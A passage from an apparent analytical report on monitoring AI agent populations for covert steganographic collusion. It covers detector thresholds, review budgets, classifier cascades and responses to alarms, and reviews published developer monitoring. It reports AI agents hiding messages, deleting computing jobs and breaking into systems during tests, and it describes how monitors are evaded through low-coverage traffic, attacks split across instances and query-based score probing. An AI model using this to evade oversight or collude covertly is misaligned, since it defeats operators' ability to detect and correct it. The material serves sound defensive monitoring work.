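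The sequential test needs about 15 conversations to catch the pair on the example platform that hides content in a quarter of its messages. The pair has one conversation a day, so if the platform gave both agents new identities every week, the test would start again after seven conversations and would rarely get far enough to raise an alarm. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* therefore suggests linking sessions through stable agent identifiers.

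The same difficulty arises when several agents share the work. Mohsin and Rahman cite experiments by Makins and co-authors in which an attack split across several model instances got past monitors that checked one instance at a time. Defenders could prevent this only if they knew which instances belonged together.

If agents lack stable identities, the operator can group messages by something more permanent, such as the customer's account or the prompt template. This works badly if the agents sending hidden content are a small part of the group. For a customer with 100 agents and about 33,000 messages a day, one conversation with 20 messages containing hidden content would move the daily average by only 0.11 standard deviations.

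Combining evidence across agents works very well if many of them have learned the same way to hide content. Suppose 50 conversations from one template each have hidden content in 5 of their 20 messages. A detector that judged each conversation separately would have only a 0.08% chance of catching any one of them. The average score across all 1,000 messages would be 7.9 standard deviations above normal, so a detector that used this average would almost certainly raise an alarm. But a harmless phrase in the template that raised every message's score by 0.25 would produce the same average.

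## Where should the threshold be set, and how much review does it need?

However the operator combines its evidence, it ends up with a list of scores and has to decide which ones a person should look at. The example platform's detector has a recall of 90% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. To see how it would do at stricter thresholds, suppose that its scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for clean messages, and the same curve shifted upwards for messages with hidden content. The two known rates determine the shift. The threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above the average clean score and 1.28 below the average score for hidden messages, so the averages are 3.61 apart. At any other threshold,

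recall = Φ(3.61 − *z*),

where *z* is the threshold's distance above the average clean score and Φ(*x*) is again the share of a standard bell curve below *x*.

| False-alarm rate | Recall | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision | Staff needed, compared with today's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 90 | 99,999 | 0.09% | 200 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 70% | 70 | about 10,000 | 0.7% | 20 times |
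| 1 in 10,000 | 46% | 46 | about 1,000 | 4% | twice |
| 1 in 100,000 | 26% | 26 | about 100 | 20% | a quarter |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13% | 13 | about 10 | 56% | a twentieth |

This detector's AUROC of 0.995 would be excellent by laboratory standards. Even so, with each tenfold cut in false alarms, it misses another 13 to 24 of the day's 100 hidden messages. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is 20%; it would have been 47% if recall had stayed at 90%.

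The bell curve is an assumption, and real detectors may lose recall faster or more slowly. For the best probe in Mohsin and Rahman's committee experiment, the same calculation predicts a recall of 62% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but the probe reached 70%. Their decision probe also did slightly better than predicted. These results are mildly encouraging, but they did not measure recall at false-alarm rates below 0.1%, and the lower half of the table depends on the shape of the curve there.

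### A fixed number of reviews

The simplest rule is to review the highest-scoring messages until the staff run out of time. With 500 reviews a day, this rule sets the threshold at a false-alarm rate of about 4.6 in 100,000. Reviewers would see about 38 true alarms and 462 false ones, a precision of about 8%.

An operator can review only the 500 highest-scoring messages without knowing the base rate or the false-alarm rate, and this rule can't overload the staff. The rule also works after some changes in traffic. If an update raised every message's score by the same amount, the top 500 would be the same messages. But if an update raised the scores of only one template, messages from that template could fill the whole list.

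As the number of daily reviews grows, each extra review covers fewer hidden messages on average. On the platform, 100 reviews a day would cover 24 of the hidden messages, 500 would cover 38, 1,000 would cover 45 and 5,000 would cover 62.

The main weakness is that staff review the same number of messages however many have hidden content. On a day without hidden messages, they would still review 500 alarms, all of them false. If a trick for hiding content spread among the agents and 10,000 messages used it, nearly all of the top 500 would be true alarms, but they would make up only about 5% of the hidden messages. Reviewers who could recognise true alarms would at least notice the change and ask for help.

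An operator also can't know a day's top 500 until the day is over. To act on messages as they arrive, it has to use a threshold based on earlier days and accept that the number of alarms will vary.

### Weighing a review against the loss it avoids

A fixed budget leaves open whether 500 is the right number of reviews. To answer that, the operator can compare what a review costs with what it is likely to save. If a review costs *c*, and finding a hidden message avoids a loss of *L*, a message is worth reviewing when

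probability of hidden content > *c*/*L*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a review costs $30 and finding a hidden message avoids a loss of $100,000. The operator should then review any message with more than a 0.03% chance of carrying hidden content. The prior odds are 1 to 99,999, so the score has to multiply them by at least 30. On the platform, a score *x* multiplies the odds by e^(3.61*x* − 6.51), which reaches 30 at a score of about 2.75.

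About 0.3% of clean messages score that high. The operator would review roughly 30,000 messages a day and find 81 with hidden content, a precision of 0.27%. This would cost about $900,000 a day and avoid losses of about $8 million. The first 500 reviews would be the best value, costing $15,000 and avoiding $3.8 million in losses. In the other 29,700, the operator would find 42 more hidden messages at about $21,000 each, well below the $100,000 saved by catching one.

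Low precision alone is therefore no reason to stop reviewing. The obstacle is that the platform would need 60 times as many staff. The calculation can still help the operator decide whether to hire. At the threshold set by the current budget, the next message in line has about a 2% chance of being a true alarm, so spending $30 to review it would avoid a loss of $2,000 on average.

The number of worthwhile reviews is very sensitive to the inputs, though. It would fall from 30,000 a day to about 3,600 if reviewers recognised only one in ten of the hidden messages they looked at, if hidden messages were ten times rarer, or if each alarm also delayed a customer's work at a cost of $270.

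Counting the loss per conversation changes the result even more. The platform's 100 hidden messages belong to only five conversations, and one confirmed message may be enough to expose the rest. If the $100,000 were the loss from a whole conversation, and the detector's errors were independent, the best number of reviews would be only about 120 a day. With the threshold set for that many reviews, the detector catches about a quarter of hidden messages, but a conversation with 20 of them would have a 99.7% chance of triggering at least one alarm. If all the messages in a conversation scored alike, that chance would be only about 25%. An operator should find out how strongly errors are correlated within conversations before it hires thousands of reviewers.

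Waiting for more evidence is another way to save money. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calculates how long to wait before acting on an alarm from a system that detects computer hackers. The best policy is hard to apply, but a simpler, short-sighted version behaved much like it in simulations and did better than common alternatives, including acting after a fixed number of alarms.

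Even requiring a fixed number of alarms before review can help a good deal. Suppose the platform kept its 1% false-alarm rate but reviewed a conversation only after its third alarm. If errors were independent, about 500 clean conversations a day would reach a third alarm, which matches the staff's capacity. A conversation with hidden content in every message would usually reach it by the third or fourth message, but those messages would already have reached the receiver.

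### Limiting the share of alarms that are false

An operator may care most about whether its reviewers believe the alarms. Axelsson expected people to lose faith in a detector once half its alarms were false. A false-discovery rule addresses this by limiting the expected share of alarms that are false to some chosen level *q*. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1995:

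1. Convert each of the *m* message scores into a p-value.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the *k*-th p-value with *kq*/*m*, for every *k* from 1 to *m*.
4. Find the largest *k* for which the p-value is no higher than this limit, and flag the first *k* messages.

For example, five messages might have p-values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If *q* is 10%, their limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.1, so the procedure flags the first two.

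If the operator flags every message with a p-value up to *t*, clean traffic will cause at most about *mt* false alarms. If *k* messages are flagged in total, the share that are false alarms is about *mt*/*k*, which is at most *q* when *t* is at most *kq*/*m*.

On the example platform, limiting false alarms to 50% of all alarms would give about 28 alarms a day, 14 of them true. A 10% limit would give about five, four of them true. At either limit, reviewers would probably take the alarms seriously, but they would be idle for most of the day while the detector missed at least 86% of the hidden messages. To use all 500 reviews, the operator would have to accept that 92% of alarms were false.

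The procedure allows a lower threshold when hidden messages become more common. If there were 10,000 a day, a limit of 50% would let the threshold fall until the detector caught 65% of them. The detector would then raise about 13,000 alarms a day, far more than the staff could review.

When true cases are very few, the procedure has the opposite problem. A single hidden message among 10 million would need a p-value of about 1 in 20 million to be flagged at the 50% limit, and the platform's detector would give it a p-value that low only 4% of the time. If there were no hidden messages, every alarm would be false whatever limit the operator chose, and at the 50% limit the procedure would still raise at least one alarm on half of all days. This doesn't break the guarantee, which limits the share of alarms that are false, averaged over many days, and counts a day without alarms as zero.

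The operator also needs very accurate p-values. If it calculates them by ranking each message against a million clean ones, no p-value can be lower than about one in a million. At the 50% limit, the procedure would flag messages only if at least 20 scored higher than every clean one.

The difficulty grows when alarms are not independent. Suppose a prompt update adds an odd phrase to 1,000 clean messages from one template, and all of them get extremely low p-values. The procedure counts these as 1,000 discoveries and relaxes the p-value limit for all other messages, which lets in more than 1,000 further false alarms from other templates. The platform would have about 2,100 alarms that day, 46 of them true.

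The guarantee still holds under some kinds of positive dependence, in that such days average out against quieter ones. A stricter version of the procedure keeps the guarantee under any dependence by dividing *q* by approximately ln *m* + 0.58, which is 16.7 for 10 million messages. A limit of 50% then becomes 3%, and the detector would catch about two hidden messages a day instead of 14.

For a platform like this one, the fixed budget is the most practical of the three rules. The cost rule can show whether a larger budget would be worthwhile. A false-discovery limit makes more sense where an alarm leads directly to a serious step, such as shutting down a customer's agents, and a person can't check each case first.

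### What AI developers publish about monitoring their own agents

No developer has published figures on screening its agents' messages for hidden content. The nearest equivalent is the monitoring of agents that developers use internally, in which an AI model reads records of their work and flags signs of sabotage or other harmful behaviour. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published information about this monitoring, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary by the AI policy research organisation GovAI.

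The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which came out in April with the model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran two monitors after the fact. One read only what the agents wrote, including their reasoning, and the other also read what they had been given. For most internal users, the coverage was as follows:

| Traffic | What the monitor read | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
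| Outputs with reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | 100% |
| Other outputs with reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Exchanges in which common agent software took an action | Input and output | 25% |
| Other programmatic traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Input and output | a further 0.02% |

The fuller monitor also read everything that the output-only monitor had flagged.

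Reading only a random sample of messages reduces detection less for long tasks than for single messages. If an agent misbehaves in ten separate exchanges and the monitor reads a random 25% of exchanges, it has a 94% chance of reading at least one of the ten. If an agent sends one hidden message through a channel where the monitor reads 0.2% of messages, the monitor has a 99.8% chance of missing it, even with a perfect detector.

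The output-only monitor flagged 1.2% of the traffic it read. The fuller monitor flagged 0.3% in an early version and 1% after Anthropic let it reason before answering. The document doesn't give false-alarm rates, but if nearly all of this traffic was harmless, they must be close to these percentages.

The change to the fuller monitor shows the trade-off in the threshold table in practice. The fuller monitor raised more flags, but it also caught more attacks in one test of 69 runs where Mythos Preview had succeeded at a harmful side task, with the share caught rising from 70% to 93%. On a harder benchmark, the share fell slightly, from 90% to 87%. A tester from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also found an attack method that got past both versions almost every time, and changing the threshold on the same scores is unlikely to fix that.

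People saw only a tiny part of what the monitors flagged. A second stage of automatic filtering removed 95% of the fuller monitor's flags, and researchers read about 50 agent runs a week in total. Anthropic doesn't give the total amount of traffic, so we can't calculate what share of it people reviewed. To test the filter, the company planted five transcripts of simulated attacks in a day's traffic, and four reached the end of the process. With so few tests, the true share of such attacks that would reach the end could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. The filter also held back two real incidents in which Mythos Preview had accidentally deleted many computing jobs, probably because the filter focused on other kinds of risk.

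If the example platform had a filter that removed 95% of its 100,000 daily alarms but kept four-fifths of the true ones, staff would still face about 5,000 alarms a day, ten times what they can review, and 72 of those alarms would be true.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's update to these figures, gives much the same sampling shares and again about 50 runs a week for manual review. About half of the text from common agent software reached the fuller monitor at some point. According to the blog, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk all occurred in traffic with 0.2% coverage.

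In another case described there, agents working for an employee whose AI use was not logged deleted many computing jobs. People noticed because the jobs were gone, but they had no monitoring record to show what the agents had been trying to do. Later that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that monitoring now covered most other internal uses of its leading models as agents.

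The largest published search began after Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four incidents that the company already knew about, which involved seven test runs, and nothing else as serious. That is about one relevant run for every 1.3 million flagged transcripts. Most of the flags weren't mistakes, since a transcript can show signs of internet access without any wrongdoing, but a reviewer still has to find the few serious cases among them. The example platform's staff would need 50 years to read 9.2 million transcripts.

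A narrower search can produce few enough alarms to examine individually. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on conversations with outside contractors, who had about 133 million exchanges with its models. The Next Web reports that the same setting also turned off logging, so nothing that should have been flagged reached a reviewer. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept, its classifier flagged 62 that were not deliberate tests, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The contractors were people rather than AI agents, and the count does not show how much the classifier missed.

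OpenAI has published much less about rates. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows an agent's whole run and can pause it. The agent's user then decides whether the alarm was false and the work can continue. This gives OpenAI far more reviewers than a central team would, but these reviewers want the task finished. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt people less often. OpenAI doesn't say how often the monitor raises an alarm or how many alarms users dismiss.

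GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge how well either company's monitoring works. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but employees may notice only obvious cases. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of traffic they monitor, the share of simulated attacks that reach a human reviewer, the share that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. Its list omits the false-alarm rate and the share of reviewed alarms that turn out to be true, which outsiders would need to tell whether the reviewers' workload is manageable.

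Some evidence suggests that reviewing flags can become unmanageable. Anthropic uses automated monitors to flag faulty training tasks, such as those that a model can pass by cheating. People have to decide whether each flag is valid, and Anthropic says that by spring 2026 problems were arriving faster than it could filter or fix them. It stopped changing its training tasks for about a month to catch up. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid flags as false positives, which left flawed tasks in use for longer. It is now making flags harder to dismiss and trying to make the monitors more precise.

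### Dividing the 500 reviews

If reviewers open only the highest-scoring messages, the operator learns nothing about hidden content that the detector scores low. This approach also gives a hidden message between two scheduling assistants as much priority as one between agents that can transfer money. The platform could reasonably divide its 500 daily reviews into 350 for the highest scores, 100 for high-stakes traffic and 50 for a random sample. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, but setting some reviews aside sacrifices little, because the top 350 alarms include about 35 hidden messages, compared with 38 in the top 500.

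The random sample has to come from all traffic, regardless of score. It helps measure the base rate and can reveal a common code that the detector misses. If agents used such a code in 1% of messages, a week of 50 random reviews a day would have a 97% chance of including at least one example, though a reviewer would still have to spot it. The sample is almost useless for finding rare messages, because at the platform's assumed base rate it would include one message with hidden content about every five and a half years.

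Anthropic's experience shows why reviewers should choose some transcripts without regard to where they expect trouble. Its original search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have had internet access. The search missed a set of transcripts with access, including one of the four incidents, and Anthropic found them only while gathering material for METR. By contrast, when Anthropic checked the models that monitor training, it chose a substantial minority of the transcripts for manual review at random or by other methods that did not use the monitors' scores. Anthropic reports that its researchers found few important cases that the monitors had missed.

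High-stakes traffic should get its own share of review because the cost rule gives it a lower threshold. If a hidden message there could do ten times as much damage, it is worth reviewing at a tenth of the probability. The operator has to define this group in advance, for example as agents that can make payments, release software or change the monitoring system.

Suppose the group sends 100,000 of the platform's messages a day. With 100 reviews, its false-alarm rate can be about 0.1%, so the detector catches 70% of the group's hidden messages instead of 35%. If hidden messages are no more common there than elsewhere, this finds about one extra message every three days. The same reviews would find about two more a day if staff spent them on the next-highest scores in ordinary traffic. Giving the group its own share of reviews is therefore worthwhile only if a hidden message there would do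 roughly seven times as much damage as one elsewhere, or if its agents are roughly seven times as likely to send one. Either seems plausible for agents that can make large payments or switch off the monitor.

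## What should happen after an alarm?

After an alarm, the operator should update the probability that the message carries hidden content and base the response on that probability. On the example platform, an alarm from the detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate raises the probability from 0.001% to about 0.09%. A second independent alarm would raise it to about 7.5%, and a third to about 88%.

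The absence of an alarm also changes the odds of hidden content, multiplying them by (1 − β)/(1 − α), or about 0.1 here. If one detector flags a message and an independent one passes it, the probability of hidden content is therefore about 0.009%, still nine times the base rate.

All of this holds only if the two checks are independent. A false alarm from one must not make a false alarm from the other more likely, and the same must be true of correct alarms. One odd phrase may well set off two detectors that read the same text. Suppose that, of the messages the first detector flagged, the second flags half of the clean ones and 95% of those with hidden content. Its alarm then multiplies the odds of hidden content by 1.9 instead of 90, and the probability rises from 0.09% to only 0.17%. To find the right multiplier, the operator has to test the second detector on messages that the first has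 already flagged.

Another mistake is to count an account's alarms without counting its messages that raised none. Steinebach and colleagues considered a photo-sharing network with 95 million uploads a day and a detector that wrongly flags 0.39% of clean images. They calculated about 371,000 false alarms a day if one flagged image was enough to suspect an account, 1,446 if it took two, 5.6 if it took three and 0.02 if it took four. They multiplied the false-alarm rate by itself once for each additional image required. For four images, this gives the chance that four particular images are all flagged, but an account with 100 images has many more ways to reach four. If the day's uploads came from 950,000 such accounts, all innocent, about 640 accounts would have four or more images flagged by chance, even if the errors were independent.

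The mistake is worse in their plan for accounts already under suspicion. That plan uses a detector that misses almost nothing but wrongly flags 31% of clean images, and it treats five alarms among 100 images as enough. An innocent account would get about 31 alarms, and one with hidden messages in ten of its images would get about 38.

### A cheap detector followed by a costlier check

An operator can run an expensive check on the messages that a cheap detector flags, though not on all 10 million messages a day. On the example platform, the cheap detector flags about 100,000 messages, 90 of which have hidden content. The table shows what remains after the expensive check if it also has 90% recall.

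| False alarms by the costlier check | False alarms left a day | True alarms left a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of clean messages it receives | about 100 | 81 | 45% |
| 5% of clean messages it receives | about 5,000 | 81 | 1.6% |

A second check that wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary messages achieves the result in the top row only if its errors are independent of the first detector's. It receives only messages that already looked suspicious, so its error rate on them could be close to the one in the bottom row. Anthropic's automatic filter removed 95% of its monitor's flags, leaving 5%, which is about the same share as in the bottom row.

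Recall falls with each stage. Two independent stages with 90% recall each catch 81% of hidden messages, and three catch 73%. If the stages tend to miss the same messages, the loss is smaller, and two stages might catch close to 90%. The operator can also limit the loss by setting a lower threshold for the first detector than it would if that detector worked alone, because a false alarm there only triggers another check.

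### Cascades of AI classifiers

Developers already use this design, known as a cascade, to detect harmful requests. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) claims to be the first to put an activation probe in front of a language-model monitor.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) uses cascades against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to provide information its safeguards should block. In the final system, a probe scores the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it answers. If that score is high enough, a separate language model scores the exchange, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block it. During a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05%. The system was running in the background, so it did not block the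 exchanges it flagged.

| System | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | Real traffic flagged | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Single larger classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two language models in a cascade | 28 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The saving is large, but the cascade of two language models flagged almost as much traffic as the single classifier. Its first stage escalated about 10% of exchanges. If the two stages' errors had been independent, the cascade should have flagged about a tenth as much traffic as its second stage alone. The similar flag rates suggest that the first stage mostly saved computing and removed few false alarms, though the comparison is imperfect because the classifiers came from different models and some of the flags were probably correct.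 The last figure in the table is also uncertain because it rests on a single weakness found in 198,000 attempts.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a text classifier agreed less than those of two text classifiers, which favours combining different kinds of evidence. But they tested jailbreak attempts, so the result is evidence about which attacks the detectors miss, not about whether they raise false alarms on the same clean traffic. For hidden messages, Anwar and colleagues' steganographic gap could be used at a later stage. It measures what the receiver does with a message, so a strange but harmless phrase is less likely to cause a false alarm.

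On the example platform, a cascade that flagged 0.05% of clean messages would raise 5,000 false alarms a day, ten times what the staff can review.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) set two thresholds on a probe for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. This cascade passes requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. When it sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its weighted error was lower than that of the probe or Flash alone. They report that a cascade can do better than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error are wide. Flash alone wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short requests and 14% of harmless questions about security, compared with 0.7% and 6.7% for the selected probe.

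Flagging the highest-scoring messages without a further check makes sense when attacks are common enough that most of those messages have hidden content. When only one message in 100,000 has hidden content, even a very high score may be a false alarm, so the operator should send every message above the lower threshold to the next stage.

It is also hard to choose which range of uncertain scores to escalate when the events are rare. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a cascade that escalates items whose estimated probability of being harmful is close to the decision threshold. With a threshold of 15%, a margin of 5 points escalates items between 10% and 20%. A margin of 15 points escalates everything from 0% to 30%, and the second stage then takes up most of the running time. Nearly all messages on the platform have a probability close to zero, so a range around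 50% would escalate almost none of them, and a range that reached zero would escalate almost all of them.

Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, studied attacks on websites, using attack types that were not in their detectors' training or calibration data. They calculated costs for a service with 10 million requests a day, the same volume as the example platform. Running the commercial model Jev on every request would cost about $93,000 a year, and running Cloudflare's Clef about $614,000. If 5% of traffic reaches the more expensive check, that check becomes the larger expense once it costs more than 20 times as much per request as the fast model. If only 0.1% reaches it, the threshold is 1,000 times as much.

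They also worked out the load if one request in a thousand were an attack of a new type. As the first stage, Jev would send about 60,500 requests a day to the second stage. It would wrongly flag another 31,000 as attacks without a second check and miss 248 of the 10,000 attacks. ModernBERT, a smaller model trained on known attacks, would send 99,000 requests to the second stage and miss 6,509 of the attacks.

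Later stages cannot recover what an earlier stage dismisses. When allowed to escalate 5% of harmless traffic, Jev alone escalated 99% of attacks of one new type. That share fell to 79% when ModernBERT screened requests first and forwarded only the top 20%, and to 19% when the first stage was a simpler model based on short strings of text. With hand-written rules as the first stage, the share was 97% on that type, but on attacks published in 2025 and 2026 the rules reduced it from 98% to 73%. An operator looking for hidden messages should expect a similar risk whenever agents use a code that is new to the first stage.

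### How long to wait

After an alarm, the operator can wait for the next message instead of running another check on the same one. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats the choice between waiting and acting as a problem in stochastic dynamic programming, a method for making a series of decisions under uncertainty. Waiting too long gives a hacker more time, but acting too early disrupts honest users. The best policy is based on all future costs. A simpler "myopic" policy is based only on the current period, but it behaved much like the best policy in simulations.

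A simplified version shows how such a policy works on the example platform. Let *p* be the probability that a pair of agents is using a code, *C* the cost of suspending an innocent pair, and *L* the loss if one more hidden message gets through. A myopic operator suspends the pair when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

If *C* is $5,000 and *L* is $100,000, the operator should act when *p* exceeds 4.8%. After one alarm, *p* is 0.09%, so waiting for another message risks an expected loss of $90, while suspending the pair would cost about $5,000 on average. After two independent alarms, *p* is 7.5% and waiting risks an expected loss of $7,500, so the operator should act. If the message after the first alarm had not raised another, *p* would have fallen to 0.009%, assuming a pair with a code uses it in every message.

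The operator can also change the detector's settings while waiting. *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) found that this reduced costs significantly compared with waiting under fixed settings. For example, an operator might lower the threshold for a pair that has just raised an alarm. That would produce more false alarms from the pair, but the detector would be less likely to miss the next hidden message.

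### Matching the response to the probability

The same formula can help choose among milder responses. The dollar amounts in the table are invented, and each probability assumes the response prevents the whole $100,000 loss.

| Response | Cost to innocent traffic | Can the operator undo it? | Evidence that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the message and link it to related ones | Storage, and some loss of privacy | Yes, by deleting the log | None needed for a basic log; an alarm for a fuller one |
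| Standardise invisible characters and formatting | Almost none | Yes, if it keeps the original | None needed |
| Reword the message | Lost or changed meaning, $10 | Not once the receiver has acted on it | Above 0.01%, such as one alarm |
| Slow the exchange | Delay, $20 | It can end the delay but not recover the time | Above 0.02%, such as one alarm |
| Ask a person to review it | Staff time and loss of privacy, $30 | It can close the case, but someone has read the message | Above 0.03%, but higher if staff are short |
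| Suspend the agents | Stopped work and missed deadlines, $5,000 | It can restart them, but not always repair the damage | Above 4.8%, such as two independent alarms or a decoded message |

The operator has to adjust these levels for how well each response works. If rewording disrupted only one hidden message in ten, it would be worthwhile only when the probability of a hidden message was at least about 0.1%, and one alarm would no longer be enough to justify it. Delaying a message helps only if someone uses the time to check it. Logging preserves evidence that may be valuable later, but it doesn't stop the message.

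The costs of cheap responses also add up. At a 1% false-alarm rate, delaying every flagged message would cost about $2 million a day. If the delays prevented the loss from all 90 true alarms, they would save $9 million. But if hidden messages were ten times rarer than assumed, the delays would save only $900,000, which is less than they would cost.

### Rewriting as a defence

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) describes a graded system for text that agents send out. It first standardises every message by removing invisible characters and putting data fields in a fixed order. This leaves the visible meaning unchanged, so it can be done without grounds for suspicion. The system then looks for passwords and other sensitive data, and measures how random the text is. Later stages add noise or have a language model rephrase the message,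 and how aggressively they do so depends on what the earlier stages found. A last stage controls when messages go out and how fast. The system measures a message before rewriting it because rewriting could destroy the evidence.

Dimgba and Williams cite experiments by Roger and Greenblatt in which paraphrasing substantially restricted what models could communicate through encoded reasoning. But Motwani and colleagues judged paraphrasing insufficient, because a sender can also hide information in the choice of what a message means, and a faithful paraphrase preserves that meaning.

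Paraphrasing messages can also spoil honest work. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports a test with ChatDev, a system in which several agents develop software together. The agents tried to build four simple programs, ten times each. Without paraphrasing, 15 of the 40 attempts succeeded fully. That fell to four when software paraphrased every message, and to three when the paraphraser also took the context into account. At least half of each drop came from one program, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Paraphrasing also failed to remove some hidden channels.

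These results are a strong argument against paraphrasing all traffic. Paraphrasing only flagged messages spares most honest agents but leaves every message that the detector misses untouched. Dimgba and Williams found that, with a strict threshold, the detector can miss nearly all messages with hidden content. If the operator rewords messages, it should keep the originals, and it may help to vary the method. Dimgba and Williams cite work on computer networks in which defenders changed how they standardised traffic over time to make it harder for the communicating parties to adapt.

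### Alarms with a common cause

The operator should check whether alarms share an innocent cause before anyone responds to them individually. Kisielewicz and colleagues looked at 21 websites with at least 50 harmless test requests each. Jev escalated none of the requests sent to 11 of the sites, but it escalated 88% of those sent to one site, whose software added a stray pair of curly brackets to its requests.

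If a similar quirk in one template caused 10,000 of the example platform's daily alarms, reviewers would need 20 days to open them individually. Because the alarms would share one cause, reviewers could investigate them as a group. The alarms would also amount to roughly one piece of evidence, so the operator shouldn't multiply the odds once for every alarm.

Closing the whole group is risky, though. If one of the 10,000 messages has hidden content and a reviewer opens 20 at random, the chance of finding it is 0.2%. It is better to remove or standardise the phrase in copies of the messages and run the detector on them again. Messages that still score high do so for some other reason and should go back in the queue. The operator can then correct the template so the phrase doesn't cause more alarms the next day.

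### After a confirmed case

If an agent is confirmed to have sent a hidden message, agents that share its template, memory or files, or that have exchanged messages with it, are more likely to be using the same code. The July attack on Hugging Face spread through a shared message board, which shows how strong such links can be. A shared template alone might be a much weaker link.

Suppose the operator identifies 100 linked agents and estimates that 10% of their messages carry hidden content. An alarm from the same detector, at the same threshold, raises the probability that a message carries hidden content from 10% to 91%. A message that raises no alarm still has a 1.1% chance of carrying it, more than a thousand times the platform's usual base rate. The 100 agents send about 33,000 messages a day, so even if none carried hidden content, the detector would raise only about 330 false alarms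 a day.

The estimate depends on which agents the operator includes. If the operator included so many that just one message in 1,000 carried hidden content, a flagged message would have only an 8.3% chance of carrying it. The operator should start with the most closely linked agents and widen the search if it finds more cases.

If the reviewer has recovered the code, the operator can also try it on every logged message from the linked agents. This may reveal hidden messages that never raised an alarm, which is the main reason to keep logs even when they seem useless.

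### When to act on weak evidence

Waiting for strong evidence is a bad policy when harm would be fast and severe. In July, the agents' message board was busy within hours of the first request for help, so a reviewer who opened the case the next morning would have been far behind.

Suppose two agents on the example platform can release a $50 million payment, and holding it for a few minutes costs $100. By the formula, a hold is worthwhile if the chance of fraud is above 0.0002%, and the platform's base rate of 0.001% is already higher than that. If each hidden message in such an exchange could trigger a fraudulent payment, the operator should hold and confirm every payment of that size, with or without an alarm.

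The argument is much weaker for suspending whole conversations. At a 1% false-alarm rate per message, suspending a conversation after its first alarm could stop about 91,000 innocent conversations a day. An automatic response to a single alarm should therefore block only the dangerous action and end after a short time unless another check supports the alarm.

Attackers can also exploit automatic responses. Kisielewicz and colleagues added about 3,000 characters of meaningless data to harmless requests, and Clef then escalated 97% of them. A second stage able to examine ten requests a second would reach capacity at about ten padded requests a second, compared with 200 ordinary ones. On a platform that suspended agents after one alarm, someone might use the same trick to get a competitor's agents suspended.

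Visible responses give colluding agents information too. In the same study, a program that could see Jev's scores kept editing attacks until their scores fell, and got 43% of them past Jev within 300 queries. Many of these successes were partly luck, because Jev escalated the same requests 60% of the time when asked again. Agents that see only which messages the operator stops would have less information, but they could still learn to avoid whatever triggers a response. If the operator instead held every large payment, the holds would reveal nothing about the detector.
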